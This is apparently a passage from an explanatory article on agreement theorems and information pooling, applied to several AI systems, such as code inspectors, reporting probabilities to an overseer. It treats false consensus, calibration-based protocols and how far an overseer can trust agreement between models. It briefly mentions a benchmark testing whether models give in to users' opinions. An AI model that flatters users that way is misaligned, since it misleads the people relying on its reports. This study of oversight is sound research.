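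If every system speaks once per round and hears everything, the number of rounds needed need not depend on the number of systems. On Kong and Schoenebeck's scale for information, a yes-or-no event has at most one bit of uncertainty. As long as some system's private information could add more than ε bits on its own, the next round of announcements reveals at least another ε/2 bits on average. The exchange must therefore reach a point within 2/ε rounds where no system could add more than ε bits on its own. For ε = 0.01, that takes at most 200 rounds.

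### Which steps fail for other reasoners

If the priors differ, the averaging in Aumann's proof still works for each system separately, but q₁ and q₂ are now probabilities of A within M under different priors, so they need not be equal. Two systems with no private information and priors of 0.1 and 0.3 will announce 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 forever. Neither system's probability changes, so the exchange has settled without agreement. The alternating announcements are not a martingale, and the squared differences between successive announcements, each 0.04, add up without limit. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a procedure that leads to agreement without a common prior, but its message bound includes a term that grows with the number of possible states.

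A listener that misreads a report may rule out the true state, and its next announcement no longer reflects what the speaker knew. The announcements can still stop changing. Suppose the code inspectors treat every report as new, independent evidence. After announcements of 0.3 and 0.72, the first inspector counts its own finding again and moves to 0.91, and the second then moves to 0.996. The announcements soon settle near certainty, although the evidence supports only 0.72.

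Noise is less harmful if the listener knows how it arises. Aaronson analysed a protocol in which the systems deliberately add small random errors to their reports to make the calculations easier for reasoners with limited computing power. A listener who knows the distribution of the errors can treat a noisy report as weaker evidence and still update correctly. The observer's probability remains a martingale, although the reported numbers do not form one, and the systems come within ε of each other after at most 2/(δε²) messages.

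Noise that the listener doesn't know about leads to misreading, and the reported numbers never quite stop changing. If each report has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the errors alone add 0.005 to the expected squared change in every round. After 50 rounds they have added 0.25, which is the most an ideal exchange could produce in total.

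## Does agreement mean that private information has been pooled?

Two ideal reasoners can permanently agree on a probability even when they could work out the answer by comparing what they saw. Suppose two systems each see the toss of a different fair coin, and the question is whether the coins landed on different sides. Each system says 0.5 whichever side it sees, because the other coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. Their announcements therefore reveal nothing about the coins, and both systems keep saying 0.5 however many times they exchange probabilities. Given both tosses, the probability would be either 0 or 1.

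Kong and Schoenebeck call this a false consensus. It is compatible with Aumann's theorem, which guarantees only that the final probabilities are equal. The systems are calibrated, since they give a probability of 50% and the coins differ half the time. But as in the example of the two files whose date formats might not match, their Brier score is 0.25, the same as if neither had looked at a coin.

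### Exact numbers usually reveal the evidence

Now suppose that each coin lands heads 60% of the time. A system that sees heads gives a probability of 0.4 that the coins differ, and one that sees tails gives 0.6. The first announcement therefore reveals the speaker's coin. The other system also knows its own coin, so it can reply with 0 or 1.

The exchange would not have stalled if one coin had been biased. If only the first speaker's coin is biased, the first announcement is 0.5 either way, but the reply is 0.4 or 0.6 and reveals the second speaker's coin. Even if the coins are correlated, as long as all four results are possible, the exchange stalls only when two heads are exactly as likely as two tails and heads followed by tails is exactly as likely as tails followed by heads.

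Two ideal reasoners with finitely many possible observations reach a false consensus only for exceptional priors. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that, for almost every prior, exchanging exact probabilities once is enough for the two to agree on the probability they would have reached by sharing their evidence directly. This is because two different observations produce the same probability only if the prior satisfies an exact equation, which a randomly chosen prior almost never does.

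But real priors are not chosen at random. A system with no information about which date format is more common may well assign each a probability of exactly 0.5, and then the exchange stalls.

Rounding also brings false consensus back. If both coins land heads 52% of the time, the exact announcements are 0.48 and 0.52, but systems that round to the nearest tenth say 0.5 in both cases. The same happens for any shared bias between 0.45 and 0.55, so the exchange can stall even when the coins aren't exactly fair. Reporting whole percentages narrows this range but doesn't eliminate it. There are only 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100, so a system that could have read any of 10,000 files must give the same report for at least 100 of them.

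Rounding is especially risky when two files are harmless apart and dangerous together. Suppose one file disables a safety check in 1 out of 250 software changes, another file independently relies on that check in 1 out of 250, and a change is faulty only if both happen. A system that sees only one of the files should announce 0.004 if that file has the dangerous property, and 0 otherwise. Both round to 0%, so when both files have the dangerous property, each system reports 0% for a change that is certain to be faulty. This affects only 1 change in 62,500, so it barely changes the average Brier score, but it could matter a great deal if the fault is severe. Reporting one more decimal place would prevent this error.

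### Substitutes and complements

Pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the others, and complements if each is worth more. Two systems that read the same error log have perfect substitutes, because the second reading adds nothing to the first. The two fair coins are perfect complements, because either coin is worthless alone but answers the question for someone who has seen the other.

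Kong and Schoenebeck call pieces of private information substitutes if they are independent given the answer, and complements if they are independent before anyone knows the answer. The two code inspectors' findings are substitutes, and the coins are complements. The table shows how many bits of uncertainty about the answer each piece of information removes on average.

| Case | One piece alone | The other alone | Sum | Both together |
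|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code inspectors | 0.0230 | 0.0475 | 0.0705 | 0.0678 |
| Fair coins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coins that land heads 60% of the time | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.999 |

Complements make false consensus possible but not inevitable. The biased coins are strong complements, yet a single exact announcement pools them. The hidden bits in chained parity are also complements, and exact probabilities pool those too.

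Medical tests can be either kind, as Neyman points out. Two tests may detect different sub-types of a disease and so complement each other. Suppose half of all patients are ill, the two sub-types are equally common, and each test detects one of them perfectly. A negative result on one test lowers the probability of illness from 1/2 to 1/3, and a negative result on the other lowers it to 0. Other tests tend to give false positives for the same patients. A second positive result then raises the probability of illness by less than it would if the tests' errors were independent.

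Similarly, when two systems inspect code, their observations may be substitutes if they are different symptoms of one fault, such as crashes and slow responses. The observations may be complements if each system inspects one side of an interface, because what matters is whether the two sides fit together.

### Why agreement is enough for conditionally independent evidence

Kong and Schoenebeck proved that false consensus cannot occur when the systems' evidence is independent given the answer. More precisely, if each system's private information would add at most ε bits to the public record of announcements, then the private information of all n systems together would add at most nε bits.

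Let W be the answer and let X and Y be two systems' private information. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits that X reveals about Y, and a vertical bar means "given". The proof starts from an identity:

I(X; Y) − I(X; Y | W) = I(Y; W) − I(Y; W | X)

If the evidence is independent given the answer, X provides no information about Y to someone who knows W, so I(X; Y | W) is zero. Since I(X; Y) can't be negative, both sides of the equation are zero or more. Y therefore provides no more information about W to someone who knows X than to someone who doesn't.

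The value of both pieces together is the value of X plus whatever Y adds to it:

I(X, Y; W) = I(X; W) + I(Y; W | X) ≤ I(X; W) + I(Y; W)

Adding the other systems one at a time gives the same result for n systems. Their combined information is worth at most the sum of what each system's information is worth alone.

The last step is to show that this still holds after the systems have exchanged announcements. Each announcement depends only on the speaker's own evidence and the public record, so it can rule out some of the speaker's possible observations but can't link one system's evidence to another's. The evidence therefore stays independent given the answer and the announcements. If each of the n systems could still add at most ε bits, together they can add at most nε bits.

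Suppose ten systems could each add at most 0.001 bits, so that together they could add at most 0.01 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the average squared gap between the probability implied by the record and the full-information probability is then at most 0.0035, which means a typical gap of about 0.06 or less.

The inequality reverses for complements. If X and Y are independent, I(X; Y) is zero, so Y is worth at least as much to someone who knows X as to someone who doesn't. Each system's remaining information can then be worth nothing on its own while the combined information is worth a lot, as with the fair coins.

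The theorem covers any kind of announcement, including coarse messages. Agreement in the theorem's sense means that no system has much left to add, on average over all the cases that could have arisen. Matching numbers are not enough. In the earlier case, two inspectors both start at 0.4 but should end at 0.8, and each still has evidence that the other hasn't taken into account.

Matching recommendations are even weaker evidence of pooling. If the inspectors exchange only "block" or "release" and use a threshold of 0.5, both always recommend release, because neither ever has a probability above 0.4. They agree even on changes that show both warning signs and are probably faulty. Their evidence is independent given the answer, but all of it remains private. Under the theorem, up to 0.095 bits can remain unpooled here (twice the larger of the two values in the table), and the actual amount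 is 0.068 bits.

### Evidence that partly overlaps

Systems often share some of their evidence, so their evidence isn't independent given the answer. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) covers many such cases with a condition called rectangle substitutes. A rectangle is the set of cases left after narrowing each system's possible observations separately. Every exchange of announcements leaves a rectangle, because each announcement narrows only the possible observations of the system that made it.

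For a given rectangle, let B₀ be the expected Brier score of an observer who knows only that the case lies in it. Let B₁ be the score after the observer also learns the first system's evidence, B₂ the score after learning the second's instead, and B₁₂ the score after learning both. The condition is that in every rectangle

B₂ − B₁₂ ≤ B₀ − B₁

In other words, the first system's evidence must not improve the forecast more for someone who has the second system's evidence than for someone who doesn't. Two systems that read the same log satisfy this condition because the left side is zero. The fair coins violate it because the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.

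The condition must hold in every rectangle because an exchange can reveal the shared evidence and leave only complements private. Suppose two systems read the same log, which puts the probability of a fault at 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance. Each system also reads its own file, which uses one of two equally common date formats. The probability of a fault is 0.1 higher than the log alone implies if the formats differ, and 0.1 lower if they match. At the start, the log matters most and the inequality holds, with 0.01 on the left and 0.09 on the right. Once both systems have announced 0.8, only the formats remain private, and the inequality fails. Both systems stay at 0.8, although pooling their information would give 0.9 or 0.7.

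Frongillo and colleagues proved that under rectangle substitutes, close agreement implies accuracy. If the average squared gap between the two systems' probabilities is at most 4ε, the average squared gap between each probability and the full-information probability is at most

10ε^(1/3)

The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals, placed so that the two systems' probabilities usually fall in the same one. The second system can then usually guess which interval contains the first system's probability, so being told would barely change its own. If an outside observer knew the interval, learning the rest of the first system's evidence would move the observer's probability by no more than the interval's width. By the substitutes condition, that evidence is worth no more to the second system than to the observer, so the second system must be close to the full-information probability.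 Narrower intervals limit how far the remaining evidence can move the observer's probability, but they also make the two systems' probabilities more likely to fall in different intervals. The cube root comes from the best compromise between these two effects.

The bound is too loose to be useful in practice. If the systems' probabilities typically differ by 0.01, the bound allows an average squared error of 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 an overseer can guarantee by ignoring both systems and using the prior. To guarantee a typical error of at most 0.1, the two probabilities would have to be within about 0.00006 of each other. Actual errors may be much smaller, but an overseer can't rely on the bound when systems report two decimal places.

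The theorem shows that a small violation of the condition raises the error bound only slightly. If the inequality fails by at most δ on average, however the cases are divided into rectangles, the bound grows by only δ. In the example with the log and the date formats, δ is 0.01, which equals the squared error of the consensus on 0.8.

In general, two ideal reasoners may nearly agree for a long time and then disagree sharply. Frongillo and colleagues also show that under rectangle substitutes, systems that are close enough on average stay fairly close from then on. Ostrovsky found a comparable condition, called separability, for prices in prediction markets.

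Whether two findings are substitutes can depend on how one measures error. Suppose 1% of changes are faulty, and two inspectors each look for a different sign that appears in half of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones. Among faulty changes, and among sound ones, the two signs appear independently. Seeing one sign raises the probability of a fault to 0.09, and seeing both raises it to 0.50. Measured in bits, the two findings are substitutes, as Kong and Schoenebeck's proof implies. Measured by the Brier score, they are complements, because learning one finding improves the expected score by about 0.0004 for someone who doesn't know the other and by about 0.0010 for someone who does.

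Frongillo and colleagues extend their theorem to a family of error measures that includes the one based on bits. That measure suits rare disasters better than squared error does, because 10⁻² and 10⁻¹⁰ are far apart under it, while their squared difference is only about 0.0001. Using it doesn't reintroduce false consensus, because the bound in bits also limits the squared error.

### How bad can agreement be?

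In August 2026, Bedaywi and colleagues examined how much an overseer can lose by relying on agreement when none of these conditions holds. In their setting, two systems see different evidence and repeatedly announce which action each rates best. The overseer then acts, and everyone receives the same payoff.

In a simplified version of their worst case, two systems each hold a random whole number from 0 to 99, and the overseer must name the last two digits of the sum. Whatever number a system holds, it gives each of the 100 possible answers a probability of 1%. If the reward for a correct answer is slightly higher when the answer is 00, both systems recommend 00 at once and never change their recommendation. They are right 1% of the time. Announcing probabilities would not help, since the probabilities don't depend on the numbers the systems hold. If each system instead stated its number,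 which takes seven bits, the overseer would always be right.

Spreading the evidence over more systems can make the result worse. In one example, three systems each hold such a number, and the overseer must name the last two digits of two sums: the first number plus the second, and the second plus the third. The systems again agree at once, but their shared answer is right only once in 10,000 cases.

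Bedaywi and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the payoff two systems receive once their agreement is final. If payoffs are never negative and the best possible procedure needs k bits of communication, the systems receive at least 2^(−k/2) of that procedure's payoff. The fair coins need two bits, one from each system, so the limit is one half, which is exactly how often a guess based on the agreed 0.5 is right. For a problem that needs 20 bits, the limit falls to about 0.1%.

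Their alternative is to have each system answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about its evidence instead of seeking agreement. In the earlier example, where the two numbers were either equal or one apart, asking each system whether its number was odd would have shown which.

The procedure, called regularity-based coarsening, automatically finds suitable questions for other problems. It treats observations with the same answers as identical and replaces each action's payoff with its average over those observations. For every action and every rectangle, this averaging must change the rectangle's contribution to the expected payoff by at most ε. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/ε² questions are always enough, however many observations are possible. Each system then answers its questions, and the overseer takes the best action given the answers.

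We can see why this works by comparing it with the best k-bit procedure, which sorts the cases into at most 2^k rectangles and takes one action in each. Averaging the payoffs changes each rectangle's contribution by at most ε, so the procedure loses at most 2^k × ε. An overseer who has all the answers does at least as well as this procedure on the averaged payoffs. The overseer's expected payoff is the same in the original problem, because the averaged payoffs are true averages over the cases with the same answers.

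With two possible actions, such as blocking or releasing a change, getting within δ of the best k-bit procedure takes on the order of 2^(k+1)/δ² bits. For k = 2 and δ = 0.1, that is about 800, up to a constant factor. This is more than the odd-or-even problem needs, but it could be far less than sharing all the evidence would take if each system had read thousands of pages. The guarantee requires only that some short procedure exists, which Bedaywi and colleagues show is a weaker requirement than rectangle substitutes or the more general weak-learning condition.

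The growth with 2^k seems hard to avoid. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, a fast method for finding perfect procedures would in the worst case produce ones that need on the order of 2^k bits. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP. The proof turns the search for questions into the problem of colouring a network so that no two linked points share a colour.

A more immediate obstacle for an overseer of language models is that the method needs a complete table of how often each pair of observations occurs and the payoff of each action in each case. The method's running time grows with the size of this table. Two systems reading source code could see too many different files for anyone to write such a table. The overseer would have to choose the questions by judgement instead, for instance by asking each system which date format its file uses.

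## Can the guarantees hold without a shared prior or perfect reasoning?

Two systems can agree quickly, and sometimes pool much of their evidence, without sharing a prior or reasoning perfectly. They do need good track records on many similar questions with known outcomes. Other attempts to relax the assumptions tried to approximate the Bayesian calculations, but this took an extremely large amount of computation.

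### Imitating ideal reasoners

An ideal reasoner needs a probability for every possible state of the world, and a world described by 10,000 yes-or-no facts has 2^10,000 possible states. Aaronson asked whether systems with limited computing power could still have the conversation that ideal reasoners would have. Agreement alone is too easy a goal, because two systems that ignore their evidence and always say 1/3 agree at once. Aaronson therefore requires that a referee with unlimited computing power, who sees the evidence and the transcript, be almost unable to tell the systems from ideal reasoners.

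Each system must be able to evaluate the quantity in question for any fully described state. It must also be able to draw random examples of what the other system might have seen, and of what the other would then consider possible.

Suppose the first code inspector announces 0.3. The second draws examples of what the first might have seen and estimates what the first would have announced in each case. Each estimate requires further examples of what the first would think the second had seen. The second then gives more weight to the examples that fit the announcement. Every message adds another layer, in which each earlier example needs its own set of new ones. With 1,000 examples per set, a four-message exchange takes about a trillion examples.

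The number of steps doesn't depend on how much evidence the systems hold, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Setting ε = δ = 1/2 only requires the two probabilities to be within 0.5 of each other half the time, yet Aaronson's bound then exceeds 2^36,864 uses of the two basic abilities. Aaronson conjectures that 1/(δ³ε⁶) could be reduced to 1/(δε²), which in this example would replace a factor of 512 in the exponent with 8. The systems would also need fewer steps if they could directly sample examples that fit the messages so far, instead of drawing a huge number and keeping the few that fit.

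### Doing without a common prior

Aaronson's simulation still assumes a common prior. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops that assumption and considers N agents that must agree on M objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states. For example, an objective could be whether a software change is faulty, with value 1 in the states where it is. With probability at least 1 − δ, every pair of agents must come within ε of each other on every objective.

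The agents first exchange their expected values until some common prior could explain all their current beliefs. Such a prior may appear because messages help agents tell states apart. If two agents disagree about how likely state a is relative to state b, the conflict disappears once one of them can tell which of the two holds. The agents then adopt the common prior and follow Aaronson's protocol. The total number of messages is at most of order

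MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles the first term and multiplies the second by 8. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 128. The number of states, D, can be an even bigger problem, since each additional yes-or-no fact doubles it.

Nayebi also proves that in the worst case every procedure needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, a bound that doesn't include D. A stronger bound, of order MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), applies to procedures that first construct a common prior and in which each bit changes the relative likelihood of two states by at most a fixed factor. Here ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are. Nayebi concludes that people aligning AI systems should agree on a small set of objectives instead of trying to encode all human values.

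The proof of the upper bound assumes that as long as the agents disagree, some message will soon rule out a state for one of them. This assumption seems to fail for the earlier pair of systems with priors of 0.1 and 0.3, because their announcements never rule anything out.

For agents with limited computing power, the time in Nayebi's bound grows exponentially with D. Even for two agents that already share a prior, with one objective and ε = δ = 1/2, the bound is a number with about 19 trillion digits. Rare events cause a more basic difficulty. Nayebi shows that when two priors differ by a small amount ν, a method based on random sampling can need on the order of 1/ν samples before the conversation starts. Two inspectors who disagree only about a one-in-a-million fault could therefore need about a million samples.

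### From beliefs to track records

An overseer can't easily check whether a system has a particular prior or updates it correctly, but it can check how often the system's numbers were right. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* replaces the assumptions about beliefs with a condition on past exchanges, called conversation calibration. Take all past cases in which the other party announced v′ in round k − 1 and the system then announced v in round k. Let yₜ be 1 if the event happened in case t and 0 if it didn't. The system is conversation-calibrated if, for every k, v and v′,

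Σ (v − yₜ) = 0

where the sum runs over those cases. In other words, when the system replies 0.4 to an announcement of 0.3, the event should happen 40% of the time, and the same should be true when it replies 0.4 to an announcement of 0.08.

Suppose the second code inspector ignores what the first announces and always repeats its original report. A log of 10,000 past changes might look like this.

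| First inspector announced | Second inspector replied | Changes | Faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 135 | 97 | 0.72 |
| 0.08 | 0.40 | 765 | 263 | 0.34 |
| 0.30 | 0.07 | 765 | 173 | 0.23 |
| 0.08 | 0.07 | 8,335 | 467 | 0.06 |

The second inspector passes the ordinary calibration test, because 360 of the 900 changes it rated 0.40 were faulty. But it fails the test for conversation calibration, because the share of faulty changes among those 900 was 0.72 after one announcement and 0.34 after the other. The overseer can correct this by replacing each reply with the share in the last column, so when the reports are 0.3 and 0.4, the corrected reply is 0.72. The product rule also gives 0.72, but it requires the overseer to know the prior and assume that the findings are independent, which this correction does not.

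The accuracy of the correction depends on how many changes the log contains. The top row has 135 changes, so the 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.04. A log of 1,000 changes would have about 14 in that row, and the standard error would rise to 0.12.

Real systems may announce so many different numbers that few exchanges match exactly. The formal definition therefore groups the other party's announcements into ranges and allows a small calibration error. It also requires calibration only against the latest announcement, not the whole sequence. With ten ranges, an overseer has ten groups to check per round, instead of 100,000 possible sequences after five announcements.

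### Why good records lead to agreement

If both parties are conversation-calibrated over enough cases, they come within ε of each other in at least a 1 − δ share of cases after about 1/(δε²) rounds. This matches Aaronson's bound for ideal reasoners. Suppose one party announced v′ and the other replied v. Since the event happens in a share v of such cases, replacing v′ with v improves the average Brier score by exactly

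(v − v′)²

For example, when the second inspector answers an announcement of 0.30 with its corrected 0.72, the score on those changes improves by 0.42², or about 0.18. If the two reports in some round are still more than ε apart on more than a share δ of all cases, that round improves the overall score by more than δε². The score starts at 1 at most and can't go below 0, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such rounds. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 2,000. If the opening reports are calibrated, their Brier score is at most 0.25, which lowers the limit to 500, the same as in the martingale argument for ideal reasoners.

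*Tractable Agreement Protocols* also shows how to make any predictive model conversation-calibrated. The method keeps the model's first prediction and produces later ones by running a standard calibration algorithm separately for each round and each range of the other party's last announcement. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the cases, so the mix of software changes can vary. Ideal reasoners with a correct prior are automatically conversation-calibrated.

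With more than two systems, it is enough for one system to be conversation-calibrated with each of the others, and each of them with it. No system has to be calibrated against every combination of the others' announcements, of which there would be a billion with ten systems and ten ranges.

Like Aumann's theorem, this result doesn't rule out false consensus, since two systems that always say 0.5 about the fair coins are conversation-calibrated.

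### Leaving no improvement for either party to find

In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) strengthen the condition so that agreement also gives some information about accuracy. Each party has its own data and a class of models to fit to them, such as linear functions. In each case, one party makes a prediction from its own data and announces it. The other then predicts from its own data and the announced prediction, and they alternate for a fixed number of rounds before both learn the outcome. They never share their data, so the method could also work for a doctor and a model that can't interpret each other's evidence.

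The stronger condition is called no conversation swap regret. A party's regret is how much worse its predictions were than those of the best model in its class, chosen with hindsight. To check the condition, we group past cases by round, the other party's last number and the party's own reply. Within each group, no model in the party's class should have a lower squared error than that reply, even when the model is fitted to the outcomes of just those cases.

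For 765 changes, the first inspector announces 0.08 and the second gives the corrected reply of 0.34. Conversation calibration requires only that 34% of these changes be faulty. But if most of the faulty ones involve unusually long files, and the second inspector can see file length, a model that used file length would predict better. The second inspector then has regret if its class includes such a model. If the class contains every constant forecast, having no conversation swap regret implies conversation calibration.

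As before, large changes from one round to the next improve the score, so the exchange must reach a round where the predictions barely change and both parties predict nearly the same thing. Nothing in either party's class improves much on that party's own predictions, so nothing in it improves much on the other party's either.

Whether those predictions are as good as those from a joint class of models that use both parties' data depends on the weak-learning condition. This condition requires that whenever some joint model predicts better than the best constant forecast, at least one party has a model in its own class that also does. That party's model need only be slightly better than the constant forecast, but the requirement must hold for every possible distribution of cases.

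Collina and colleagues prove that the final predictions are at least as accurate as the best joint model if the weak-learning condition holds and neither party has swap regret. A party has swap regret if some model in its class is more accurate than the final predictions within a group of cases that all received the same prediction. Suppose some joint model were more accurate overall. It would have to be more accurate in at least one such group, say the cases where the final prediction is 0.3. Because the prediction is constant in that group, the weak-learning condition implies that one party has a model that is also more accurate than 0.3 there. That party would then have swap regret, which contradicts the assumption. If swap regret is small rather than zero, the conclusion holds approximately.

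Linear functions satisfy the condition. A linear function of both parties' data is the sum of a linear function of one party's data and a linear function of the other's. If the sum is correlated with the outcome, at least one of the two functions must be too, and the party whose data it uses can use that function to improve on a constant forecast.

The fair coins fail the condition if the joint class includes the rule "predict 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match". This rule is always right, but neither party can do better than predicting 0.5 from its own coin alone.

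### A guarantee for ideal reasoners under any prior

Collina and colleagues also obtain a new result about ideal reasoners with a common prior. Once the reasoners agree, their shared probability is at least as accurate as the best linear function of their combined data, whatever that prior is.

When agreement is exact, there is a short proof. Let p be the agreed probability and y the outcome. Since p is the first system's posterior, the error y − p averages to zero for everything that system might have seen. The error is therefore uncorrelated with any function of the first system's data, and for the same reason with any function of the second's. It must also be uncorrelated with any sum h of two such functions, and with p itself. Expanding the squares gives

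E[(h − y)²] = E[(p − y)²] + E[(h − p)²]

so h can't be more accurate than p. Linear functions are sums of this kind, but the argument covers all other such sums too.

For the fair coins, the best linear function is the constant 0.5, so the guarantee is true but useless. The guarantee is quite strong for the code inspectors, because the best linear function of the two warning signs has a Brier score of 0.0779, compared with 0.0775 for the full-information probability and 0.09 for a constant forecast. The linear function does worse in the rare case where both signs appear, giving 0.57 when the full-information probability is 0.72.

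An exchange can also do much better than the guarantee. In the three-clue example of chained parity, the best linear function of the hidden bits can use only the first clue and scores 0.21, while exchanging exact probabilities lowers the score to 0.1775.

### Passing predictions through a network

Systems may also work in sequence. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) studies agents that each see their predecessors' predictions and some of the available measurements. Each agent fits a linear model to these inputs and passes on only its prediction.

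Even if the agents together see every measurement, the last one may not be able to predict well. Suppose y and the noise x₁ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One agent measures x₁, and the next measures x₂ = y − x₁. The two measurements together determine y exactly, since y = x₁ + x₂. But x₁ alone doesn't help predict y, so the first agent always predicts 0 and passes on no information. The next agent's best prediction is then x₂/2, with a mean squared error of 1/2.

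A third agent that also sees x₁ can solve the problem by doubling the x₂/2 it receives and adding x₁. In a two-way exchange, the first agent could do this itself after receiving the reply. Measurements that are useless at first may therefore have to enter the network more than once.

Kearns and colleagues prove that a long enough chain predicts nearly as well as the best linear model with all the measurements, if every M consecutive agents together see all of them. After D agents, the chain's squared error exceeds that model's by at most an amount of order M/√D. Each agent could copy its predecessor, so the error never rises along the chain. The error also can't keep falling by a large amount, so a long chain must contain a stretch in which the predictions barely change. Every agent in that stretch has removed whatever error its own measurements could explain. Since their predictions are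 nearly the same, none of the measurements can explain much of the remaining error.

Adding more agents without making the chain longer may not help. Kearns and colleagues show that a hub that receives one prediction from each of many agents can, in the worst case, still have a substantial error, even if the agents together see all the information. An overseer who collects a single report from each system is in the same position. On two real datasets, however, accuracy was strongly related to the number of agents feeding into a prediction, and error also fell quickly as chains grew longer.

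In *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation*, Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) asked how best to design such a network when each agent sees one measurement. If each agent hears from only one predecessor and there are at least three measurements, no finite chain is guaranteed to match the best linear model exactly. Even a designer who knows how the measurements relate to the outcome can reduce the worst-case excess error only in proportion to 1/D.

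Two predecessors per agent are enough for a perfect match. For d measurements, a single fixed network works for every distribution, with order d² agents in total and a longest chain of order d log d. If the designer knows the distribution, the longest chain can be shortened to order d. In the worst case, any design needs at least order d² agents, which is on the order of 10,000 for 100 measurements. The two-predecessor design also has a very large constant factor.

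Bateni and colleagues also describe other 2026 work that improves the guarantee for given chains. Once D is larger than about M², the best possible bound on the excess error is of order M²/D. For M = 10 and D = 10,000, this lowers the bound from about 0.1 to 0.01, ignoring constant factors. Related work covers agents that pass on log-odds for yes-or-no outcomes.

### How many past cases the guarantees need

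The main drawback of replacing a common prior with track records is the number of past cases needed. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* guarantees fast agreement after about 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases, up to a constant factor. That is 8 billion cases for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and about 2 million for ε = δ = 0.2. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses every case. Two inspectors that each use only two numbers and face a stable mix of changes need far fewer, as the log of 10,000 cases shows. Collina and colleagues also give simpler methods for cases drawn from a fixed distribution.

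The parties must also learn the outcomes. An overseer who blocks a software change may never find out whether it was faulty unless someone investigates it. If only released changes enter the log, it will contain few outcomes for the pairs of reports that most often lead to blocking.

The guarantees hold on average over many cases, so they give little assurance about a question unlike any in the log. The parties can also keep disagreeing in a share δ of cases, which may include the rare faults that matter most.

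## Are the probabilities that language models state beliefs in the required sense?

The agreement theorems describe reasoners whose stated probabilities are posteriors. A language model's stated probability is generated text, and Konigsberg argues in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that Aumann's theorem therefore doesn't apply to language models at all. The argument is partly right, but an overseer needs only reports that help predict the outcome, whether or not they express beliefs. Experiments can test whether a model's reports help in this way.

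### Konigsberg's argument

Konigsberg's first point is that a posterior is a probability that something is true of the world, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. It may print that the chance of rain is 70% because those words are a likely continuation of the prompt. It also has no standing opinion to revise, so when another model's objection is added to its input, it simply computes a new output. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues similarly that training teaches a model how people express confidence but not how often those people are right.

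Second, Aumann's reasoners differ because each has observed something the other hasn't, whereas two models with the same prompt have observed the same thing. The models' answers differ because training made them respond differently to the same input, or because each answer is a random sample. Konigsberg calls this pseudo-disagreement and holds that it is evidence about the models but not about the world. Agreement between models is no better as evidence about the world, since models trained on similar data tend to produce similar outputs.

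Konigsberg also notes that two distinct models never share a prior, because training on identical data from different random starting points produces different weights. But people don't share priors exactly either, so the argument depends mainly on its claims about belief and information.

### A report can be evidence without being a belief

Konigsberg is right about two runs of one model on one prompt. Both runs use the same information about the world, so two reports of 0.7 should combine to 0.7. A second run can only reduce random variation. If the reports vary around the model's average with variance v, averaging n of them improves the expected Brier score by v(1 − 1/n). With a standard deviation of 0.05, that is at most 0.0025. The variation can also be very small. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked the open model GPT-OSS-120B the same questions about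 share prices five times, and 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs.

Konigsberg's claim is too strong for two different models. Suppose both read the same file, and the first gives a change a 0.3 probability of being faulty. In half of the past cases where the first model reported 0.3, the second gave a high number, and 50% of those changes were faulty. In the other half, the second gave a low number, and 10% were faulty. The second model's report then moves the right probability from 0.3 to 0.5 or 0.1, so it is evidence about the change as well as a fact about the model. An overseer would learn nothing from it only if they had already worked out everything the file implies, in which case they would not need to ask. In the SynthAVE project, where many model configurations judged the same shopping data, the panel likewise outperformed every individual judge.

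In general, a report r is evidence of a fault if, given what the overseer already knows, r is more likely when there is a fault than when there isn't. It moves the log-odds by

ln( P(r | fault) / P(r | no fault) )

For the first code inspector's 0.3, this is ln(27/7), as before. The calculation doesn't require the inspector to believe anything. The overseer would learn just as much if the inspector printed "red" instead of 0.3 and "green" instead of 0.08.

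Konigsberg considers the objection that models have internal representations that track the truth, and replies that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing that it is cold. But a thermometer reading is still good evidence of the temperature. Aumann's proof requires only that a system's number equal the event's probability within each cell of its partition, and a system could meet that condition without a worldview or a stake in the outcome. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for testing whether models give in to users' opinions, likewise uses "belief" to mean the probability a model states, and assumes nothing about the model's inner states.

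Tools also change how the information condition applies to models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave agents 41 questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents, which they could search and read with ordinary software tools. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 5.8 tool calls per question when the folder held only the relevant documents and 18.4 when it also held irrelevant ones. Adding the irrelevant documents lowered the accuracy of the six models tested by 4 to 18 percentage points. Each agent sees only what its own search finds, so two agents that open different documents have private information in Aumann's sense, even if they are runs of the same model.

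The remaining point in Konigsberg's argument is that nobody should assume a model's stated probabilities behave like posteriors without measuring whether they do.

### Biased reports and empty reports

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), three Claude models did well, with median errors across tasks of 0.066 for Opus 5, 0.073 for Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Sonnet 5. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), two GPT-6 models had errors of 0.157 and 0.187, and both were overconfident.

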